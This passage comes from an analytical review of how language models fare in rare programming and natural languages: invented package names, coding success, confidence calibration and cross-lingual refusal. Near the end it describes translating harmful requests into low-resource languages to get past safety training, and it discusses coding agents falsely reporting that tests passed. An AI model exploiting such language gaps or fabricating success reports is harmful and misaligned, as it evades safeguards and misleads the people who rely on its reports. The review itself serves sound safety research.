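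The remaining differences come from how many packages each model names. Churilov's counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned about 1.06 packages per usable answer and DeepSeek V3.2 about 0.67. Sonnet's individual suggestions are therefore more reliable than DeepSeek's, but its answers have more chances to contain an invented package. The rate per mention is more useful to a programmer deciding whether to install a particular package, while the rate per usable answer is more useful to someone who runs whole answers without reading them.

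Churilov's "refusals" are answers without usable code, including empty replies and replies of "none". They have little to do with declining harmful requests. The 2024 study told models to reply "None" when a question needed no code, so if Churilov kept that instruction, many of these replies were probably appropriate. Others might be abstentions from tasks that were hard for the model. If so, the usable answers are to easier questions, and the adjusted rate of 3.14% is lower than it would be if the model had attempted every question.

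### Python and JavaScript change places

All five newer models invented packages more often in Python (4.4% to 6.0% of package mentions) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). The difference was wider per answer, at 5.1% against 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because JavaScript answers mention fewer packages. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, all five have a higher rate in Python and a lower rate in JavaScript.

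Some of this reversal may come from a difference in method. Churilov took names from import statements as well as install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues asked the models for package names. JavaScript imports normally use the package's own name, but Python imports may use a different one. Churilov removed the common mismatches with a list of about 1,157 module names, but any that remain would raise only Python's rate of invented packages. Krishna and colleagues also relied on imports, and they found Python worse in models from the same period as the baseline.

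Method probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Python's rate would fall to JavaScript's only if roughly half of the remaining invented Python mentions were mismatches, or two thirds for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The baseline's install commands, which involve no such confusion, also had a higher rate in JavaScript than in Python for 10 of the 14 models. Churilov suggests, but doesn't test, that Python's naming conventions are harder to learn because its package names mix several styles and often differ from module names.

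### A Rust figure that is probably too high

The largest study of invented packages in Rust reports a far higher rate than Churilov found in Python or JavaScript. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. They extracted 48,494 references to crates, Rust's equivalent of packages, from the code. Of these, 10,779 (22.2%) were not in their list of real crates. The rate ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus.

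Model size made no clear difference to how often models invented packages. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the rate was 20.4% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 20.1% for the largest (32 billion). Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also made no clear difference. The largest Qwen model's rate stayed between 20.7% and 21.1% as the temperature rose from 0 to 5. In the 2024 baseline, by contrast, open models at the highest temperatures invented more Python packages than they named correctly.

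These results look odd enough to justify checking how the names were counted. The check below is an independent analysis of the published rule and examples, and Zheng and colleagues do not draw its conclusions.

Their rule treats three things as crate references: the first name in a `use` declaration, the name in an `extern crate` declaration, and any name at the start of a path, meaning one that comes before a double colon. The path rule also catches ordinary code. The following two lines are valid Rust, and they start a new thread using only the standard library, which comes with the language:

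```rust
use std::thread;
thread::spawn(|| println!("hello"));
```

The rule would extract `std` from the first line and `thread` from the second. The list of real crates includes `std`, but `thread` is a module inside it, so half the references in this correct program would count as invented. Zheng and colleagues interpret such cases as models mistaking a module for an external crate or failing to declare it first. Either error is possible, but the procedure they describe doesn't check for the declaration, so it can't distinguish those errors from correct code.

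The ten most frequent "invented" names support the same conclusion. The most common is `thread`, with 1,086 occurrences. The next four are the lowercased names of the standard Rust types `Duration`, `TokenStream`, `Ordering` and `VecDeque`. Programmers often write these types before a double colon, as in `Duration::from_secs(5)`.

The other five are `trefcell`, `tu32`, `ttcplistener`, `thashset` and `tpoll`. Each is the name of a standard type with a "t" in front. Models are unlikely to have independently invented a crate called `tu32` 282 times, so the "t" more likely comes from indentation. Software often stores a tab as `\t`, and if the backslash is lost, an indented `RefCell::new` becomes `tRefCell::new`. The paper doesn't confirm this, but it does acknowledge that its parser may mistake other identifiers for crates.

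Some of the paper's other examples have similar explanations. It lists `downcast-ref` as a near miss for the real crate `downcast-rs`, but `downcast_ref` is a standard Rust method, and programmers usually write a double colon after it. It traces `winuser` to the Windows API, but the well-known Rust crate `winapi` has a module of that name. The paper's findings that invented names resemble real crates or come from other ecosystems may therefore partly reflect its parser's mistakes.

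According to Zheng and colleagues, 45.47% of the invented names are really modules. Removing that share from the 10,779 leaves about 5,880, or 12.1% of all references. (Removing the modules from the total as well gives 13.5%.) Neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate:

- The paper counts 13,332 occurrences of invented names other than modules, more than its 10,779 invented references in total. The 45.47% therefore probably comes from a larger set of answers.
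- The names that remain probably include types and parsing errors such as `tu32`, which would make 12% too high.
- The rule can also err the other way, because a type counts as a real crate if someone has registered a crate with the same name. That would explain why `thashset` is in the top ten and `hashset` isn't.

If much of the count is ordinary Rust code, that would help explain why model size and temperature had little effect, since small and large models alike write paths with double colons. The study is therefore weak evidence that bigger models are no better at remembering crates. The same caution applies to the 24.7% that Krishna and colleagues report for Rust, because they also counted any name before a double colon.

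### Rust and Ruby from requested package lists

Asking for package names directly avoids the problem with paths. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, did this with eight open models of one to eight billion parameters. For each of four languages, they built 1,000 tasks from the descriptions of the 1,000 most popular packages in that language's registry. Averaged over the models, the share of suggested names that were invented was 22% for Python, 23% for JavaScript, 35% for Ruby and 38% for Rust. All eight models had a higher rate for Rust than for Python or JavaScript.

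The larger Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek models invented a smaller share of their Rust packages than the smaller models did. The rates for the larger and smaller models were 18.5% and 39.9% for Gemma, 33.7% and 63.1% for Qwen, and 44.8% and 49.1% for DeepSeek. These models are mostly different from the ones Zheng and colleagues compared, but the results are another reason to doubt that size is irrelevant in Rust.

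Djire and colleagues also found that standard-library modules can distort the count for Python, because they come with the language and so are not in the registry. Counting them as invented would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3% at the models' ordinary settings, and by as much as 9.4 points with one of the defenses tested. The correction for Ruby was about two points. The paper gives no figure for Rust, so standard-library names may still account for some of its 38%.

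The four sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. The thousandth most popular package in a small registry is probably more obscure than the thousandth in npm, which has millions of packages. The result shows that small models invent more names when asked about popular Ruby and Rust packages, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the language.

### Go packages and compressed models

Many people quantize models to run them on their own computers, which saves memory by storing the model's numbers with less precision. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how quantization affects the packages that Qwen models name in install commands for Go, a language common in server software. On Stack Overflow questions, the smallest model invented 40.6% of its packages at full precision, 43.0% at 8 bits and 96.1% at 4 bits. But the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on the same questions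 fell from 34.0% at full precision to 10.2% at 4 bits.

The absolute rates are hard to interpret. Go identifies packages by web address, and Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its address didn't respond. They note that Go can sometimes download a package from an address that fails this test. More than a quarter of the packages counted as invented in one 4-bit model's answers to Stack Overflow questions were file paths, which are errors but not made-up packages. The study tested only Go, so it can't show whether models do worse in Go than in Python.

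For the 2024 baseline, Spracklen and colleagues ran all the open models in quantized form and considered the effect on accuracy negligible. If quantization increases the rate of invented package names more than it lowers test scores, it caused some of that year's gap between open and commercial models.

### What reduces invented names in Rust

Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on three open models. In the first, the model checked the crates it had named and rewrote its answer up to three times if it judged any to be invented. This lowered the rate by 2.2 to 3.3 percentage points. In the second, the prompt included the five most relevant crates from a database of 10,000, along with a list of tasks the standard library already covers. This lowered the rate by 1.9 points for DeepSeek and 1.0 for OpenCoder, but raised it by 0.3 for Qwen. Neither remedy could have removed names that came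 from the parser, so their true effect may be larger.

Retrieval worked far better in the tests by Djire and colleagues, where it cut the average rate of invented packages in Rust from 38% to 13%. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. Their models only had to list packages and could copy names from the prompt. The tasks also came from descriptions of popular packages, which makes the right package easy to retrieve. In JavaScript, retrieval raised the average rate from 23% to 36%, but the increase may come from a fault in the setup, since Djire and colleagues say that the npm index or its settings need checking.

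Self-checking offers a rough test of whether a model's uncertainty about its own answers transfers between languages. In the same study, it lowered the average rate of invented packages by 23% of its original value in JavaScript, 14% in Python, 13% in Rust and 9% in Ruby. These small models could therefore detect some of their invented packages in every language, about as well in Rust as in Python. The effect varied widely between models, though. Self-checking more than halved the rate for Llama 3.1 in Python and JavaScript, but more than doubled it for the larger DeepSeek model in Python.

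A coding tool could also check each name against the registry before showing it to the user, but this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the invented name. For Rust, Zheng and colleagues recommend software that distinguishes crates from modules and compares the code with the project's list of dependencies.

### What happened to the invented names

Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, 25 (1.1%) appeared in the registries within about six months. At least one carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from taking the names.

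The study's list of package names invented by all five models, 104 after corrections, was public by mistake from April 30 to November 7, 2026. This made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. In that period, one of the 104 published names (1.0%) was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished names (1.1%). In the main comparison, which used similar names from both groups, none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished names were registered. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

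The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware packages, which the registries had removed before the models produced their answers. These packages once existed, so their names are not pure inventions, but a programmer who trusts the suggestion faces the same danger.

Registering an invented name also lowers the measured rate, even if the model hasn't changed, because a simple lookup then counts the name as real. The effect is small, at about 1% in six months, and Churilov avoids it by comparing dates.

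### Whether rates follow the amount of training data

If the amount of code were decisive, the languages should come out in the same order in every study. They don't:

| Study | Unit | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Names requested or in install commands | 15.8% | 21.3% | – | – |
| Krishna and colleagues | Answers with an invented import | 23.1% | 14.7% | – | 24.7% |
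| Churilov | Mentions in code and install commands | 4.4–6.0% | 1.7–2.9% | – | – |
| Djire and colleagues | Names requested | 22% | 23% | 35% | 38% |

The rows differ in models, prompts and units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Rust has the highest rate in both studies that compare it with Python and JavaScript, which fits the idea that models invent more packages in languages with less training code. The Stack, a public collection of code for training models, contains about 40 gigabytes of Rust, 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript, according to figures cited by Zheng and colleagues. By volume alone, JavaScript should have the lowest rate. It does in two of the studies, but in the 2024 baseline its rate was higher than Python's in every model, and nothing suggests that the relative amounts of Python and JavaScript code have since reversed. Either something other than volume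 changed, or the ranking depends on how researchers collect the package names.

Registry size may also affect these rates. When Krishna and colleagues counted, JavaScript's npm held 3.4 million packages, Python's PyPI 605,000 and Rust's crates.io 170,000. A made-up name is more likely to match a real package by chance in a larger registry, which would make JavaScript look better even if models made up names equally often in every language. In the 2024 baseline, 8.7% of 76,489 invented Python names were real packages in npm, but only 0.2% were real in crates.io. The npm figure includes JavaScript package names wrongly used in Python code, so chance matches are probably rarer still. They are too rare to explain the difference between 23% and 38% that Djire and colleagues found.

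Their tests with misleading prompts are harder to fit to a simple rule. They told the same eight models to install and use packages that don't exist. On average, 57% of the packages the models then named in Rust did not exist, compared with 73% in Python, 76% in JavaScript and 86% in Ruby. Rust went from the highest rate of the four to the lowest, and was lowest in every model. The researchers had only confirmed that the names were absent from PyPI and npm, so a few may be real in Rust or Ruby.

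A package's popularity may matter more than the language's. In code from real chats, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that module names appearing in hundreds of snippets were never invented. When five newer models answered some of the same prompts, 47 of the 403 distinct Python modules they used did not exist. This fits the statistical argument about rare facts, since even Python has many packages that few people mention.

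The amount of training data in a language may still affect small models, which invented more package names in Ruby and Rust than in Python. The strongest models cannot be soundly compared across languages, because Churilov tested only Python and JavaScript and the Rust count is unreliable. None of these studies includes a language as rare as Racket or Gleam. Those languages have small package registries, and many of their programs use only the standard library, so a model could write failing code without inventing a package.

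## Skill and stated confidence in unfamiliar programming languages

Code that uses only real packages can still fail. Researchers run a model's code against tests to measure its success rate in each language, and they judge the model's stated confidence against that rate.

### Ordinary languages with little training code

Giagnorio and colleagues gave four models the same problems in nine languages. The models saw a description and the opening line of each function and had to write the rest without worked examples or the ability to run the code. The hardest of the three benchmarks, McEval-Hard, has 227 problems. The table shows how often the code passed every test, over ten runs.

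| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% | 71% | 70% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% | 48% | 40% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% | 32% | 27% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% | 48% | 45% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% | 33% | 28% |
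| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Success ranged from 59% to 89% in Python and Java, from 27% to 84% in the five low-resource languages, and from about 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Among the five low-resource languages, the number of repositories predicts success only loosely. The lowest and highest rates are both from Haskell, where o3-mini did three times as well as Qwen 3. Both Qwen models did slightly worse in Haskell than in Racket, which has a seventh as many repositories. Lua has about half as many repositories as R but had a higher success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python.

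The training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini end in October 2023, and by March 2024 GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and seven in MoonBit. On the two easier benchmarks, success in these languages reached 20%, but some of those problems require little knowledge of the language. One is to compute the volume of a cube, and the correct line of MoonBit is also correct in Java. Adding five similar examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's success in Gleam on one of the easier benchmarks from 7.6% to 15.5%. All four models are old, and newer ones have had more Gleam code to learn from, so these scores don't show how well a current model writes Gleam.

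Models also make different kinds of errors in rarer languages, which affects how much harm a missing warning can do. In Gleam and MoonBit, most failures were syntax errors: about two thirds for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini. A compiler rejects such code at once, so the programmer learns of the failure even if the model expressed no doubt. In the low-resource languages, syntax errors typically made up less than 10% of failures. Most of the wrong programs there were valid code that crashed or gave a wrong result. A programmer without good tests could mistake some of them for working programs, so an honest statement of confidence is probably more useful in Racket or R than in a language the model can't write at all.

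### Rarity and deliberate difficulty

Programmers invent esoteric languages as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like play scripts. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests for its problem.

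The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 6.2% on the first attempt, even with the full documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 got the best result under any method when it could see the results of running its code and revise it up to five times. It solved nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, where programs run across a two-dimensional grid, and all nine were among the 20 easiest.

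These languages are rare and also deliberately designed to be hard to write, and Sharma and Chopra are inconsistent about which matters more. When describing the benchmark, they call the exotic syntax the more important cause of difficulty. In an appendix, they argue instead that scarcity of training data is decisive, because models that win medals at mathematical olympiads can plainly handle hard problems. But olympiad proofs use notation that models know well, so the comparison doesn't show that models could cope with an awkward notation if they had seen more of it.

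Sharma and Chopra's other evidence for scarcity is that the type of error changes in the rarest languages. GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid but wrong code in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, and mostly invalid code in Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. But by their own counts, Whitespace is more common than Befunge-98, with 125 tagged GitHub repositories versus 86, so the counts don't support treating it as rarer. They acknowledge that a causal test would need an artificial language with controlled syntax and varying amounts of training data.

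Similarity to a known language seems to help here too. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sharma and Chopra, tested a different set of languages that includes Pyth, a terse relative of Python. They report that examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than in languages unlike any common one.

Gleam and MoonBit are therefore better evidence about the effect of a language's rarity. Their designers meant people to use them, and Gleam's creator checked 50 of the translated problems without finding a major fault. A model that fails in these languages mainly lacks exposure to them.

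### What coding agents can do

A model that can run its own code does far better. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, on the same 80 problems. The agents could run programs locally without limit and submit each solution to hidden tests up to three times. The table compares four of the agents with GPT-5.4's earlier results from a single prompt.

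| Language | Tagged repositories | GPT-5.4, one prompt | GPT-5.4 agent | Claude Opus 4.6 agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | Kimi K2.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 98.8% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 87.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

With tools, GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the problems to solving 99.7% of them, so the low scores on the original benchmark don't reflect what models can do with tools. An earlier agent test on the EsoLang-Bench project site reached only 13.8% in Brainfuck, which suggests that results depend heavily on the model and set-up.

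The agent results also help separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. Whitespace has far fewer repositories than Brainfuck, yet every agent did better in Whitespace. Haiku's success rate was 81% in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck. When agents can test their code, a language's design seems to matter more than how many examples of it exist, at least among very rare languages.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents partly avoided the unfamiliar language by writing Python programs that generated the code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Opus's from 64 to 27. Describing the strategy in words hardly helped weaker agents. A small library of Python helper functions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 12 problems to 64, but Haiku's only from 4 to 7.

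These differences don't show up in scores for common languages. On SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real Python projects, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%. In the four esoteric languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% and GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%. A company that uses its own in-house language therefore can't assume that two models with similar Python scores will work equally well in that language.

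More recent results cover languages that people use at work. *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (OpenAI, October 2026) introduces MultiLangBench, in which a model builds a version of the database engine SQLite from scratch in each of 20 languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026). That is a high score for a large piece of software, but the model could do much worse than average in some languages, and someone would still need to find the faults in an engine that fails one test in eight.

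On one benchmark, models appear to reverse the usual pattern by doing better in a low-resource language than in Python. *Why Elixir Is the Best Language for LLMs* (Davenport, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, describes results from AutoCodeBench, a Tencent test with about 196 problems in each of 20 languages. For 97.5% of the problems in Elixir, a low-resource language, at least one of more than 30 models found a solution, compared with 63.3% for Python. If the Python problems are harder, this result is weak evidence about the languages themselves. Because the measure pools all the models, it also doesn't show how reliable any one of them is.

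A model's skill therefore depends on its tools as well as the language. A well-calibrated GPT-5.4 would state almost no confidence in its Whitespace code when answering a single prompt, and near certainty when it can run the code.

### Stated confidence in 37 languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* takes its name from the claim in psychology that people with little skill overestimate themselves the most. It tested GPT-4o, o1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and three smaller models from the Mistral and Phi families. The models answered multiple-choice questions about programming, such as which types of variable begin with a dollar sign in Perl. There were from 90 questions for Ceylon to 1,000 for most of the common languages.

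The study measures confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model states a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the study averages these numbers for each language. For relative confidence, the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more confident of answering. A rating system like those used for chess players turns many of these choices into a score for each question, scaled so that the highest score is 1 and the lowest is 0.

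The study defines overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. GPT-4o was more overconfident in languages where it did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, and was sometimes underconfident in common ones. Overconfidence had correlations of 0.80, 0.68 and 0.74 with language popularity rankings from GitHub, the engineering association IEEE and the TIOBE index, and the study concludes that rarity predicts overconfidence.

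Relative confidence isn't a probability, so it is a poor basis for the study's suggestion that stronger models may be underconfident. Their relative scores fall below their accuracy, but the scale alone could produce that gap. A model that answered every question correctly would still have to rank some questions above others, so its average relative confidence would be below 1 and it would look underconfident.

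### A model with constant confidence

A model that states the same confidence in every language, as in the earlier English and Yoruba example, would produce the pattern in absolute confidence. If it always states 0.85 and is right 85% of the time in Python, 60% in Racket and 5% in Gleam, it is overconfident by 0.25 in Racket and 0.80 in Gleam, and not at all in Python.

The same holds for a model that adjusts too little. If its average confidence in a language is $a + b \times \text{accuracy}$, then

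$$\text{overconfidence} = a - (1-b) \times \text{accuracy}$$

Here $b$ is the number of points confidence changes when accuracy changes by one point. It is 0 in the example above. Overconfidence is the same in every language if $b$ is 1, and grows as accuracy falls if $b$ is below 1. For example, with $b = 0.5$, a 40-point drop in accuracy lowers confidence by 20 points and adds 20 points of overconfidence.

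The 37-language pattern is therefore evidence that $b$ is below 1, meaning that confidence doesn't fall enough, and no further bias is needed to explain it. Signs of a further bias would be confidence that rises as accuracy falls, or confidence that is worse at separating right from wrong answers in a rare language than in a common one with the same accuracy. If a model can rank its own answers by how likely they are to be right, a developer can fix its confidence by rescaling it for each language. Otherwise, the model's warnings will still be misleading after rescaling.

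In Python, the constant model's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check. To detect such cases, Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, also use the Brier skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{p(1-p)}$$

$B$ is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always states its share of correct answers, $p$, has a $B$ of $p(1-p)$, and skill is $1 - B/[p(1-p)]$. In Python, the constant model, which always states a confidence of 0.85, has a $B$ of 0.1275, the same as $p(1-p)$, so its skill is zero. In Racket, $B$ is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.85² = 0.3025 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, so its skill is −0.26. The developer could already have seen from the zero skill in Python that the stated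 confidence carried no information about individual answers.

### Problems with the reported correlations

The study's plots use its definition of overconfidence, but several of its tables instead use absolute confidence minus relative confidence. This difference doesn't take accuracy into account, so it can't show whether a model is overconfident. In the tables, it correlates positively with accuracy across languages (0.775). Taken at face value, that means "overestimation" is greater where models do better, the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The paper draws that conclusion in one passage but elsewhere treats the same correlation as a measure of the effect's strength.

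In one table, the row for models is also identical to the row for languages, including p-values of about 2 in 100 million. Six models are far too few to produce p-values that small, so the models row is probably a copying error.

The paper describes its correlations with rarity inconsistently. The table labels them as correlations with "perceived performance", the paper's term for confidence, but the text describes them as correlations with overconfidence. Even if the table is right, the result depends on which way the rarity scale runs. If higher numbers mean rarer languages, models state more confidence in rarer languages, which would be a striking result, but if higher numbers mean more popular languages, models state less confidence in rare ones, as they should. The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these readings.

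It is also unclear how many languages these correlations include. An independent check of the reported significance levels suggests roughly 10 to 20, whereas the 0.775 figure fits a sample of 37. The popularity rankings may have covered only the better-known languages, in which case the result excludes the rarest ones.

### Regression to the mean

Chance can produce some of the same pattern, since a model looks overconfident wherever bad luck lowers its test score. Psychologists have made this objection to the original Dunning-Kruger findings.

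Chance has a larger effect when there are fewer questions. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 4.8 percentage points with Ceylon's 90 questions, but only 1.4 points with COBOL's 1,000. Chance might therefore explain modest overconfidence in Ceylon, Ada or Racket, which all have fewer than 150 questions, but it is a poor explanation for overconfidence in COBOL.

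Researchers could remove the problem by using half the questions to sort the languages by accuracy and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that luck in the first half would not carry over to the second. Popularity rankings have a similar advantage, since chance errors in a test don't affect them. This is why it matters whether the study's correlations with rarity refer to confidence or to overconfidence. But the study used different questions for each language, and neither method corrects for real differences in their difficulty.

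The study also tested code generation in eight languages, including Ada, Prolog and Elixir, and found a slightly lower correlation of 0.734. The table with this result doesn't specify which quantity is correlated with accuracy. The evidence that confidence fails to adjust therefore comes mainly from the plots of multiple-choice results, which make the direction of the effect plausible but don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

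### Calibration studies in common languages

Other work on code measures calibration more directly but covers only widely used languages. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next 100 Python tasks that tend to produce insecure code. After writing each program, each model stated how likely the program was to work and how likely it was to be secure. The researchers then tested the programs for both.

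| Model | ECE, whether the code works | ECE, whether the code is secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.55–0.59 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42–0.44 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about 0.77 | 0.24–0.25 |

The errors were mostly overconfidence, so models can be badly miscalibrated even in common languages. The security figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, but the scoring counted any code that failed those tests as insecure. A model could correctly judge that a program would be secure if it worked, and still count as overconfident because the program failed the tests. The figures for whether the code works don't have this problem.

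Siddiq and colleagues then asked the three models to fix 125 real vulnerabilities in C, Java, PHP and Python projects. Each model's ECE for security rose to between 0.70 and 0.73. GPT-4o-mini was worst calibrated in Python (0.77) and C (0.76), and somewhat better in Java (0.66) and PHP (0.59). These figures don't rank the languages, because the fixes differed from one language to another. They do show how much the task matters, since GPT-4o-mini's ECE in Python alone rose from about 0.41 on short programs to 0.77 on whole projects. A comparison of Python and Racket that also changed the type of task could easily confuse the effect of the task with the effect of the language.

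Recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence scores to match its past accuracy, may be of limited help. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested three recalibration methods on seven models for detecting defects and vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The methods often improved calibration scores but didn't consistently improve decisions about which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. One likely reason is that rescaling changes confidence levels far more than it changes how answers rank by confidence. Rescaling for Racket might likewise correct a model's average overconfidence without showing which programs are wrong.

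Gros and Devanbu offer a little more hope for transfer. They trained a small model on Python problems to estimate, from its internal activity, which lines of another model's code would need changing. The detector showed some signs of working on errors in ordinary text, provided they refitted its probabilities. If this also holds between programming languages, which they didn't test, a detector trained on Python could help rank Racket answers, though it would need some Racket data to set the scale.

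These three studies cover Python, C, C++, Java and PHP. They show that models are often overconfident about code and that calibration varies with the task, but they can't show whether calibration gets worse as a language gets rarer.

### False reports of success

A coding agent can also mislead by reporting that its program works when it doesn't, or that tests passed when it never ran them. None of the agent and calibration studies above measures whether this happens more often in rare languages. Sharma and colleagues logged every command and submission, but scored only the hidden tests and did not compare the results with the agents' reports.

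An agent could plausibly be either more or less overconfident in a rare language than in a common one. It may have no compiler or testing tools, which leaves it to report on code it couldn't run. But if it has a compiler and makes frequent syntax errors, the constant error messages may give it less reason to assume that its next attempt will work.

A false report can also be an honest mistake. In one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten program that failed the hidden tests, then switched to a Python generator and passed them all. Sharma and colleagues note that quick local tests often miss unusual cases. An agent that truthfully says its program passed its own tests is being honest, even if the program is wrong. If it says this without having run the tests, it has fabricated the result. Reviewers can tell the two cases apart from a log of the agent's commands, but not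 from the hidden test results.

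## Refusal when the same request is made in different languages

Refusal is easier to compare across languages than confidence, because researchers can keep the request the same. They translate a set of harmful English requests into other languages, send every version to the same model, and count the refusals or the harmful answers. If a model refuses 95 of 100 requests in English but 60 of them in Yoruba, the transfer gap is 35 percentage points. A second set, made up of harmless requests on similar subjects, shows whether the model can distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Yoruba or declines more of everything.

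Translation and grading can both distort the measured gap in refusal rates between languages. A badly translated request may no longer be harmful, in which case answering it is not a safety failure. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025 and warn that machine translation often changes the meaning of prompts or makes them ungrammatical. Of these studies, 23 used a model judge and only four relied on human graders alone. Model judges can miss subtle harm, and two of the studies found that an automatic toxicity scorer gave significantly different scores depending on the language. Translating the text into English before grading it may help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of toxic text in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

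### The 2023 results and what has changed

In the best-known result, from 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English requests into several low-resource languages and got GPT-4 to answer 79% of them in at least one of those languages. The rate for any single low-resource language was lower than 79%. In high-resource languages the figure was under 15%, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. Deng and colleagues found that users were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They considered both people who come across such content by accident and people who try to obtain it.

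The models in those studies are long out of date, and newer models don't all show the same gap. When Neuwinger and colleagues translated harmful prompts from English, one open model became much less safe and another became safer. Still, both systematic reviews conclude that safety training usually works better in English than in other languages. The reviews draw on some of the same studies, including the one by Deng and colleagues, so their conclusions aren't independent.

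The reviews also count behaviors other than refusal as safety. Toxic language is the most common topic in the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues examined, and producing insults in Italian is a different fault from giving instructions for a crime. They also found that small models fine-tuned for a particular language were often safer in it than much larger multilingual models, which suggests that the gap depends more on training in the language than on model size.

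Most of the evidence comes from languages with plenty of data. The test sets in that review cover 111 languages, but Chinese appears in 22 of them and French in 19, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. The imbalance is clear when the languages are sorted into the six classes of Joshi and colleagues:

| Class | Data available | Test sets with at least one such language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plenty of both unlabeled text and labeled data | 89.7% |
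| 4 | Much unlabeled text, less labeled data | 69.2% |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labeled data | 48.7% |
| 2 | A small set of labeled datasets | 28.2% |
| 1 | Some unlabeled text, almost no labeled data | 20.5% |
| 0 | Almost none | 7.7% |

Most languages in the classification are in Class 0, so any general statement about refusal in low-resource languages rests on a small sample, made up mostly of the better-documented low-resource languages.

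Translated prompts also miss local dangers. GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave unsafe answers to Neuwinger and colleagues' translated prompts. Yet Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which the same model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test built from English requests is unlikely to include questions about those products. This failure is also more about false information than refusal, because asking whether a product is safe isn't a harmful request.

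### West African languages

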